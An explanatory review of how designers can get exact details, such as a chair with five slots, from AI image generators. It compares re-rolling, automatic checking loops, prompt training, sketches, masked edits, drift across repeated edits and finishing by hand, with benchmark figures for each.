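If a generator gets each of the chair's ten requirements right 90 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of its images will meet all ten. Four tries then give an 82 per cent chance of at least one correct chair (1 − 0.65<sup>4</sup>).

Now suppose that the model meets each of nine requirements 90 per cent of the time but draws exactly five slots only 5 per cent of the time. The average over the ten requirements falls only to 81.5 per cent, but the chance of a perfect image falls to 0.05 × 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 2 per cent. The chance of getting at least one perfect image in four tries is about 8 per cent.

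| Number of images | All ten requirements at 90% | Nine at 90%, one at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 2% |
| 4 | 82% | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 32% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one correct chair, the designer would need seven images in the first case and 154 in the second, and somebody would have to check each one against all ten requirements. Fixing the slots by hand would be much quicker. The designer would then need an image that met only the other nine requirements, and a set of four images would include at least one 86 per cent of the time.

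Generating again therefore works only when the misses are random, and many seem to be systematic. In Magrill and colleagues' test of architectural styles, for example, a generator got all four attempts at a prompt wrong far more often than it would have if its errors were independent.

In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt with the open model Qwen-Image and had a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose the best. When a prompt combined seven concepts, such as objects, colours, sizes and positions, the chosen image had everything right only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.8 per cent for prompts with one concept.

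If all the misses on those simplest prompts were random and Gemini always chose correctly, Qwen-Image would have to succeed on only about 15 per cent of single attempts to fail 16 times in a row so often. Its success rate at drawing one concept is surely higher than that, so either it failed on certain prompts nearly every time, or Gemini passed over correct images, or both.

A user can do a rough version of this test by comparing four images of the chair. Generating a few more is worth trying if each image has a different fault. If all four have six slots, more attempts probably won't help, and the user should change the wording or the method.

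### Software that checks and revises

An automatic loop replaces the user's inspection with a model that looks at the picture. Khan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models*, built a simple one that needs no extra training. Applied to the chair, it would work like this:

1. The image model generates a picture from the designer's prompt.
2. GPT-4o compares the picture with the prompt and notes any differences, such as a sixth slot.
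3. GPT-4o writes a new prompt that tries to correct them, taking into account the earlier prompts and its own earlier feedback.
4. The image model generates a new picture from that prompt, and the cycle repeats.

The system runs three rounds, so each finished picture requires four generated images and three calls to GPT-4o. Khan and colleagues found that further rounds added little. The table shows the percentage of images that passed before and after the loop on two of the three benchmarks they used, GenEval and a set of 320 prompts about negation, counting, attributes and position.

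| Requirement | Benchmark | FLUX.1-dev | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 320 prompts | 10 → 55 | 32 → 74 |
| Counting | 320 prompts | 52 → 65 | 45 → 49 |
| Counting | GenEval | 69 → 71 | 49 → 60 |
| Attribute binding | 320 prompts | 83 → 82 | 73 → 71 |
| Colour binding | GenEval | 48 → 47 | 31 → 38 |
| Position | 320 prompts | 82 → 77 | 81 → 83 |
| Position | GenEval | 19 → 49 | 34 → 45 |

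The loop helped most with negation, where the models started out worst. It did little to help them attach colours and other attributes to the right objects. On position, FLUX.1 improved a lot on one benchmark but got slightly worse on the other, so the benefit may depend on the kind of prompt.

Rewriting can also add details that nobody requested. One prompt described a couple in evening wear caught in the rain without umbrellas. In the first round, GPT-4o added a city street and a vintage car. By the third round, the unwanted umbrella was gone, but the prompt now included an instruction to make the car slightly more prominent. This may be harmless in an illustration, but a client who had approved the brief might question the addition.

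Khan and colleagues compared their loop, which uses four images, with a single image. A fairer test would generate four images from the original prompt and keep the best. Jaiswal and colleagues ran a test like this on their own loop. After each picture, their checker decides whether to stop, continue, go back a step or start again. The system usually continues by editing the current picture, so the results show the value of checking and editing together, not of rewriting the prompt alone.

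The table gives the percentage of prompts for which Qwen-Image got every concept right. Both methods could generate or edit 16 images per prompt. The loop ran two attempts in parallel.

| Concepts in the prompt | Re-rolling, best of 16 | Checking and revising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 97 |
| 3 | 74 | 87 |
| 5 | 60 | 79 |
| 7 | 50 | 67 |

The advantage grew as prompts became more complicated. With seven concepts and 12 images per prompt, the loop raised Google's original Nano Banana from 55 to 64 per cent and GPT-Image-1 from 51 to 62 per cent. This makes sense because the loop can keep the correct parts of an image while fixing the rest, whereas generating again may lose them. The comparison slightly favours the loop, though, because the budget of 16 counts only images, not the extra work of writing corrections.

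Even with the loop, about a third of the seven-concept prompts ended with at least one error in the image. These models are older than today's best, which would probably make fewer errors on the first try and leave less for the loop to fix.

### Training a prompt writer in advance

Running a loop for every picture is slow. Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *GDB-Reward*, instead use the checking to train a language model that writes better prompts the first time. Its input is a structured specification of a graphic design, with the wording, colours and layout. During training, the process has four steps:

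1. The language model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes several different prompts for the same design.
2. The image model turns each prompt into a picture.
3. Software scores each picture on how closely it resembles the original design, how attractive it looks, whether the colours and wording are right, and whether it has the right number of components.
4. Training makes the language model more likely to write prompts like those that scored above the group's average.

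Better prompts raised the combined score without any change to the image model. On 100 designs kept out of training, it rose from 0.398 to 0.559 with FLUX.1-dev and from 0.560 to 0.647 with the newer FLUX.2-dev. The highest achievable score is 0.758, because even the original design would not get full marks on every measure. With the better prompts, the older model scored about as well as the newer one did with prompts from before training.

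The gains depended on what each model could already do. Text accuracy rose from 0.446 to 0.643 with FLUX.1 but stayed at 0.87 with FLUX.2, which was already good at lettering. Colour accuracy and the number of components improved with both models.

Training takes a lot of computation up front. For FLUX.1, it took 1,368 updates, each based on at least 12 new images, on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. That is far too much for one chair, but might be worthwhile for a company that makes thousands of banners. After training, the system writes a single prompt and does no checking, so the user still has to look for mistakes.

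These results also come from the same measures that the training rewarded. As a more independent check, Deganutti and colleagues trained another model to describe each design's message, audience and tone, and compared its descriptions with the original intent. The score barely changed with FLUX.1 (52.5 to 52.7) and fell with FLUX.2 (65.0 to 61.6). The prompts improved measurable details such as colours, but there is little sign that the designs communicated their message better.

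### Models that plan before they draw

Some newer systems plan in words before they produce the picture, which might catch a problem before it needs fixing. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) tested this on 200 image tasks that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) scored 66.5 out of 100 with a written reasoning step and 59.1 without it. BAGEL, a weaker model, improved from 33.6 to 39.7 with the step. A system built on Qwen-Image-Edit did not improve significantly.

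In the same experiment, models reviewed their own pictures and tried again. Two rounds raised Gemini's score by 9.4 points. BAGEL's score was 3.7 points above its starting level after one round, but 3.2 points below it after two. Stopping early may give better results when a model can't reliably detect what is wrong with its picture.

Planning helps only if the plan is right. *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (2026) examines models that first write down each object, its attributes and the coordinates of a box for it to fill. These models can still put a cat on the wrong side of a dog. When the researchers replaced the models' plans with correct ones that had clearly separated boxes, scores rose by 13.3 points. Correct plans whose boxes overlapped as much as those in the models' own plans gave no improvement. So in these models, much of the problem with position arises before drawing starts.

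For the chair, a plan could turn "five vertical slots" into five separate boxes, which should make a sixth slot less likely. But the tests covered the positions of whole objects, and the results may not hold for parts of a single object. A designer who can see the plan could also correct it, much as ReComposer's users did.

### When the checker misses the mistake

If the checker misses the sixth slot, nothing prompts the system to remove it. In Jaiswal and colleagues' loop, the checker may then accept the picture as finished. Khan and colleagues' loop always runs for three rounds, so it may change something else instead. It also returns the last picture rather than the best one, so a correct chair from the first round could be lost by the third.

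False alarms from the checker can also damage an image. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, which used the small model Qwen-2.5-7B as the checker, a matt black pineapple turned teal in later rounds, and the teal spread to things around it. With that checker, FLUX.1's overall GenEval score rose by only 3.2 points, half as much as with GPT-4o, and its counting got slightly worse.

A checker's mistakes do the most harm when correct images are rare. Suppose a checker correctly judges 90 per cent of both good and bad images. If 35 per cent of the chairs meet all ten requirements, about 83 per cent of those it approves will be correct. That falls to about 15 per cent if only 2 per cent of the chairs meet them, as when the model nearly always draws the wrong number of slots.

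An unsuitable checker can even give the mistake a higher score. In *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, the researchers swapped the boxes for two objects in the model's plan, so the objects changed places in the picture. A widely used automatic check, which asks a vision-language model about the objects' positions, scored the swapped pictures as an improvement. Software that located the objects and compared their coordinates measured a 27-point drop. A loop that relied on the first check would have kept the reversed layout.

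## What do sketches, reference images and edits add?

A designer who can't get five slots by rewording the prompt can draw them, supply a reference image or edit the existing image. Drawing is quicker than typing for specifying position, direction and size, but words work better for materials and lighting. Editing keeps most of a good picture, but many editing tools redraw the whole image, so a request to remove the sixth slot may also move the brass button. These unrequested changes build up over repeated edits, which is known as drift. The best editing tools of 2026 drift far less than some older open models, but ordinary design software is still the safest choice for details that must be exact.

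### Why some requirements are easier to show

A sketch of the backrest shows the number of slots, their length and the gaps between them, whereas in words the designer would need a measurement for each. A cross on the picture also shows which side "left of the slots" means. Brass or a matt finish is hard to show with a pencil line, but a word or two is enough to specify either.

In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, Park, George and colleagues (2026) first studied how designers express changes without an image generator. Seven professional designers marked up pictures on an iPad with typed text, handwritten notes and symbols, or free drawing. They typed to specify several properties at once, such as a Santa hat in wine-red velvet with sequins. They used arrows and circles to move or resize things, or to copy a fabric from one object to another. They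 drew simple shapes such as ribbons, but rarely relied on a drawing alone.

### How the visual methods work

Sketch guidance became practical with ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala introduced in 2023 for Stable Diffusion. The user supplies a prompt and a second picture, such as a line drawing or a depth map, in which brightness shows distance. ControlNet keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a copy of some of its layers to use the extra picture. For one block of layers, the output becomes

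$$y=F(x;\Theta)+Z_2\big(F(x+Z_1(c);\Theta_c)\big)$$

Here *x* is the block's input, *c* is the encoded drawing, Θ stands for the original weights and Θ<sub>c</sub> for the copy. *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub> are small layers whose weights start at zero, so the model at first draws as it did before. Training gradually gives the drawing more influence.

The chair's designer could build a rough 3D model with five slots, export a depth map and generate the picture from that. The number of slots would then depend much less on the word "five". But a depth map doesn't record colour, and a thread is too shallow to show up in it. ControlNet also needs access to a model's internal layers, so outsiders can't add it to a closed model such as GPT Image 2. Park, George and colleagues describe it as a specialised tool and write that commercial products still largely limit visual input to masks and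 uploaded pictures.

Reference images can show a material, an object or a style. Many current editors turn the reference into tokens and process them together with the prompt, so each patch of the new image can take information from both. The designer could supply a photo of a beech chair, a swatch of the right teal and a close-up of the button. The model might also copy something unwanted, such as the chair's armrests. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends numbering the images and stating what each one is for.

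With a mask, the user paints over the part to change and the model regenerates only that part. In a common version for diffusion models, the software combines two pictures at each step:

$$x_t\leftarrow m\odot x_t^{\text{new}}+(1-m)\odot x_t^{\text{old}}$$

The mask *m* is 1 inside the painted area and 0 outside it. The "new" picture is the one the model is generating, and the "old" one is the original with noise added to match step *t*. Everything outside the painted area stays close to the original, although decoding the latent can still alter it slightly.

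A mask limits where mistakes can occur, but it doesn't prevent them inside the masked area. If the designer masks the whole backrest, the model may draw six slots again. If they mask only the last slot, the model may fill the hole neatly but leave the other five off-centre.

To edit by written instruction, the user supplies a picture and writes what to change, without painting anything. The model then produces a new picture. Nothing marks the rest of the image as off limits, so the 2.5 guide advises users to write "change only X" and list the details that must stay the same.

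The table lists a suggested method for each of the chair's requirements. The suggestions are judgements based on how the methods work, not on test results.

| Requirement | Method that fits | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded one-piece shell | Sketch or depth map | A line drawing can leave the curve unclear |
| Four tapered beech legs | Sketch for number and taper, text or a photo for beech | The sketch has to show all four legs |
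| Exactly five vertical slots | Sketch, depth map or design software | A masked edit can repeat the wrong number |
| Teal seat | Text, or a swatch if the shade matters | The shade may be slightly off |
| Orange stitching on the seat edge only | A line along the edge, with text for the colour | Stray stitching elsewhere |
| No armrests | Sketch without armrests, or a written edit to remove them | The edit may redraw the side of the seat |
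| Brass button left of the slots | A mark at the right spot, with the words "brass button" | Later edits may move it |
| The word MILO on the top edge | Text in quotation marks, or lettering added in design software | The word may be in the wrong place |
| Matt finish | Text or a photo of the material | The photo's lighting may carry over |
| Plain grey background | Text, or a cut-out chair on a grey layer | The cut-out loses its shadow |

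### Text, scribbles or both?

In their main study, Park, George and colleagues asked 17 professional designers and 13 design students to change images in three ways. In the text version, participants painted over a region with a mouse and typed an instruction. In the visual version, they drew and wrote on the image with a pen. In the combined version, they could use either or both. With each version, they tried to match a target picture by completing seven tasks:

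1. Add an object.
2. Change an object's shape.
3. Change a pattern.
4. Copy a property from another object.
5. Turn an object to face another way.
6. Resize an object.
7. Move an object.

Participants then rated how well each version supported iterative refinement (improving an image in repeated small steps). The combined version averaged 6.2, the visual version 5.8 and the text version 4.8, where higher is better. All three differences were statistically significant.

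Drawing was also faster than typing for the last four tasks. Turning an object took an average of 16.9 seconds with the pen and 30.3 seconds with text, not counting the wait for the new image. For the first three tasks, the differences in time were not significant.

Participants still preferred text for lighting, materials and the overall mood of a picture, and also used it for things the model could already draw from their names. One said they would write "golden retriever" because the AI knew what the dog looked like better than they could sketch it. When both kinds of input were available, 27 of the 30 participants combined them to add a new object, typically by sketching where it should go and describing it in words. That is a good way to request the brass button. Some people repeated an instruction in both forms in case the system misread one.

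People in the study found it easier to express a change with a pen, but the researchers did not score the resulting images, so the study doesn't show whether they were more accurate. The pen itself may explain part of the difference in ease, since the text version required a mouse. GPT-4 or GPT-4o first converted the marks into a structured description of the change, which then went to an image model, either FLUX.1 Kontext Pro or, for new objects, GPT-Image-1. A model could therefore still misplace the button after the designer had marked exactly where it belonged.

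*Prompting for Products* (Chong, Lo and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence on when to edit the whole image and when to edit only part. Fifteen people, nine of them first-time users of image generators, had 30 minutes to design bicycles that were feasible, novel and attractive. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the platform Leonardo.AI, where they could generate whole images from text or refine parts of an image with prompts, masks and an eraser. Ten crowd workers rated the 18 designs the participants submitted.

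The ratings correlated more with the goals in people's prompts than with prompt length or the time spent on each kind of editing. Chong and colleagues recommend starting with whole-image prompts that combine several goals, which were associated with higher ratings for feasibility and novelty, and then making local edits focused on appearance. For the chair, that would mean settling the shell and legs before the stitching. This order is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, since it consists of correlations across 15 people. A high feasibility rating also doesn't show that a bicycle matches its specification.

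### Why fixing the slots can move the button

When an editor redraws the whole image, it has to reproduce the button even if the instruction is only about the slots. The next edit starts from that copy, including any errors in it.

Even a small risk of error in each edit adds up over several edits. Suppose an edit has a 98 per cent chance of preserving each of the chair's other nine requirements, and the errors are independent. The chance that all nine survive one edit is about 83 per cent (0.98<sup>9</sup>), and the chance that they survive all five edits in a series of five is about 40 per cent (0.98<sup>45</sup>).

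In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana Pro to copy a picture exactly, then copy the copy, and so on for 100 rounds. Each round used a new session, so the model saw only the latest picture. Visible noise and distortion appeared after around five to ten rounds. Small details could disappear sooner. In a grid of cartoon faces whose eyes had four colours, the model had reduced some of the eyes to red and blue after the second round.

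Requested changes also began to fail. In another test, the model had to add one apple to a table in each round. In one run, the count stayed at seven for three rounds, although the model's reasoning summary gave the new total as eight. In the next round, the model added a whole row. A designer who tries to correct the number of slots through a series of edits may have similar problems.

Automatic checks may also miss the damage. Only two of 23 image-quality measures consistently detected it. After 20 copies, BRISQUE, a widely used measure, gave a badly degraded picture a better score than the original.

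### How much changes with each edit?

*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured drift over 100 sequences of eight edits. After each edit, the vision-language model Qwen 3.5 Plus compared the picture with the original and with all the instructions so far, then scored content consistency from 0 to 10. The score falls when something changes that was not requested.

| Model | After 1 edit | After 4 edits | After 8 edits | Average loss per further edit |
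|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.8 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit (open) | 9.5 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (open) | 9.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev (open) | 8.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

These figures overstate the gradual decline. Once a sequence scores below 6 for either consistency or following the instruction, every later edit gets zero, and some of the drop comes from those automatic zeros.

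A rough calculation can separate the two for Nano Banana 2. Its average score for following instructions was 7.99 at the eighth edit. No sequence can score more than 10, so at least 80 per cent of sequences must have completed the first seven edits without failing. The average consistency of those sequences at the eighth edit was at most 6.80 / 0.799, or about 8.5. The average after one edit was 9.6, so even the successful sequences lost about a point or more on average.

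Visual quality barely changed over the same eight edits. On a scale from 0 to 5, Nano Banana 2 scored 4.19 after the first edit and 4.20 after the last, so a chair could still look clean and sharp after the button had moved. Nano Banana Pro's score fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.05. That looks better than Tang and colleagues' results, though the pictures and tasks were different.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also found evidence that passing each output back into the model is part of the cause. They used Nano Banana 2 to make two sets of training examples from the same pictures and instructions, one by editing each picture step by step and the other by drawing four successive versions together in a grid. They then trained a copy of the same open model on each set. After eight edits, the model trained on the grids scored 4.4 for consistency, compared with 3.8 for the model trained on the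 step-by-step edits.

Other tests found similar declines in other models. In *AnchorEdit* (2026), three editing models had success rates of 95 to 98 per cent on the first edit and 45 to 57 per cent on the fifth. In *ACEdit* (2026), an unmodified model scored 3.03 out of 5 for preserving the rest of the picture after ten edits, and a version designed to resist drift scored 3.85. In *MT Forcing* (2026), a new training method reduced drift in the model SenseNova-U1.5, cutting the average shift of matching points over eight edits by 88 per cent.

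OpenAI advises making one change at a time, which helps users see what each instruction did. But this takes more rounds, and unintended changes build up if each edit starts from the last output. The designer could avoid this by making every correction to the same approved original, then combining the corrected parts in design software.

### ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Nano Banana 2

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. According to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the model is better at changing only what the user requests, and earlier changes are more likely to survive later edits without loss of image quality. Users can draw a guide for the image with the Sketch feature, or place comments on the part of a picture they want to change. The announcement supports the editing claims with videos and a customer's praise, but gives no measurements of drift.

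OpenAI's guide to the same models, however, warns that repeated edits can still change details the user meant to keep. If part of an image must stay pixel-identical, the guide recommends pasting the approved edit into the original picture.

Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that, in early tests, the new model preserved the likeness of people and pets much better than its predecessor. These were a journalist's tests at launch, not a controlled comparison, and a pet can remain recognisable when a small part of the picture has changed.

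In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks that require reasoning. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the more precise of OpenAI's two new models, came first with 56.6 per cent accuracy, ahead of Google's Nano Banana models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged both the reasoning and how well the rest of the picture was preserved, so bias towards its own company's models can't explain Sunburst's lead. But only 100 of the tasks involve several edits in a row. Yang and colleagues also found that recent models preserve appearance well and struggle mainly with reasoning, so Sunburst's lead may have little to do with drift.

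Comparisons of Nano Banana 2 with the older GPT Image 2 differ on which is the better editor. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' test, Nano Banana 2 kept more of the picture intact. But *SeamEdit* (2026), which describes a system for editing very large images in tiles, reports that Nano Banana 2 tended to rewrite structures and invent content, while GPT Image 2 better preserved the original layout. The SeamEdit evidence is weaker because it comes from a visual comparison of examples without scores, but a designer who works with very large images has good reason to test both models.

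Rankings based on votes about single edits don't measure how well a model preserves a picture over repeated edits. Tang and colleagues chose Nano Banana Pro partly because it ranked highly on Image Edit Arena, a public leaderboard, but it degraded pictures within ten rounds of editing.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, again promising more precise editing and more consistent products and brand details. Developers can now circle an object on a transparent overlay to mark it for editing. In an example from OpenAI's guide, both versions of the model turned a striped vase cobalt blue, kept the dried stems in it and removed the circle. For small edits, the guide suggests starting with a low "complexity" setting, which reduces planning. It again advises pasting the edit into the original when part of the image must not change. The independent benchmarks predate this release, so they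 can't show whether it drifts less.

### Finishing the image by hand

Some edits that are hard for an image model are easy for a person with ordinary software. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, gave 11 models 1,920 edits with exactly one right answer, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right. They compared each result with the correct picture pixel by pixel:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{pixels edited correctly}}{\text{pixels edited correctly}+\text{pixels edited wrongly}+\text{pixels changed elsewhere}}$$

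The published score averages this over several colour tolerances, from an exact match to a difference visible at a glance. Nano Banana 2 scored highest, at 17.1 per cent, followed by GPT Image 2 at 16.3 per cent.

| Edit | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a shape | 46% | 51% |
| Recolour a shape | 30% | 29% |
| Move a shape | 12% | 18% |
| Resize a shape | 3% | 8% |

The measure is very strict for small details. Suppose a brass button covers 1,000 pixels of a picture 1,024 pixels square. If the model draws the button perfectly but visibly changes 1 per cent of the remaining pixels, it scores about 9 per cent. A person might still accept a picture with a low score. The test scenes also consisted of flat geometric shapes, so the percentages may not carry over to a photograph of a chair.

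To finish the chair by hand, the designer could generate a shell with no slots, draw one slot, copy it four times and space all five evenly. They could type MILO in a chosen font, bend it along the top edge, and trace the edge of the seat with an orange line. They would also have to match the perspective, light and shadows, and repeat the work for every new view. For flat artwork such as a logo, the 2.6 models can produce SVG files, whose shapes the user can recolour or scale separately.

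Pasting part of a model's edit into the original image takes less drawing. The designer asks for a corrected backrest and copies only that area into the original, so the button and everything else outside it stay unchanged. The edges of the pasted area still have to line up, which is harder if the model has shifted the chair by a few pixels.

The user studies of prompting and sketching did not time people finishing images by hand, so it is unclear when doing so is quicker than another round of edits. It probably depends heavily on skill. An experienced designer may be able to add MILO in a minute, while someone who has never used layers may find it easier to try several more prompts.

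### Changing the goal

Many professionals avoid the problem by using generated images only for early ideas, as the car and app designers in earlier interviews did. They generate variations quickly and leave exact details to drawings or 3D models. A manufacturer would need those anyway, because a picture of a chair doesn't give the depth of its slots or the thickness of its shell.

A designer can also relax a requirement. Six slots may be acceptable in a picture that only needs to show a client the general style, and a crop can remove a misshapen leg. A designer who decides in advance which requirements to relax is less likely to drop one by accident, as happened with the marketing manager's clay style.

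If none of this works, users can give up on the generator and commission a photograph, an illustration or a 3D rendering. It is hard to tell how often they do this, because the Midjourney logs don't show why users stopped.

### Comparing the workarounds

The ratings in the last column describe how well the evidence supports each method for fine details, not how useful the method is overall.

| Workaround | What it can fix | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
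|---|---|---|---|
| Re-prompting | Missing details and unclear wording | Several rounds, with changes to other details | Moderate: large studies, but of 2023 models and overall likeness |
| Automatic prompt rewriting | Short or vague prompts | It may add details or change the meaning | Moderate: mixed results that depend on the system |
| Re-rolling | Occasional mistakes | Someone has to check every image | Moderate: benchmarks of older models |
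| Automatic checking and revision | Some errors in counts, absences and positions | Extra images, and a checker that misses mistakes | Moderate: several benchmarks of older models |
| Answering questions or editing a plan | Unstated requirements | Time before the first full image | Weak: good evidence on users' impressions, little on details |
| Sketch or depth guidance | Shape, number and layout | A drawing or 3D model, and often specialised software | Weak: a clear mechanism, but no test on a specification like the chair's |
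| Reference images | Materials, colours and particular objects | The model may copy unwanted features | Weak: mostly developers' claims |
| Drawing on the image and adding text | Position, size and direction | Switching between pen and keyboard | Weak: one good study of ease of use, with no accuracy scores |
| Masked editing | A fault in one area | Visible joins or the same mistake again | Weak: a clear mechanism and one small study |
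| Editing by written instruction | Unwanted objects, wrong colours and other single faults | Drift | Good on drift in models up to GPT Image 2, weak on newer ones |
| Pasting an edit into the original | Drift outside the edited area | Aligning the parts and hiding the join | Good: the original pixels stay in place |
| Finishing by hand | Almost any visible detail | Skill and time, again for each new view | Moderate: the method is reliable, but its cost is unmeasured |
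| Using images only for early ideas | Nothing in the image, but exact details matter less | The detailed design work remains | Moderate: several interview studies |
| Lowering the requirement | Nothing, but the image becomes acceptable | The result no longer matches the original specification | Weak: individual cases |
| Giving up | Nothing, but it ends unproductive attempts | Paying for or making the image another way | Weak: logs don't show why people stop |
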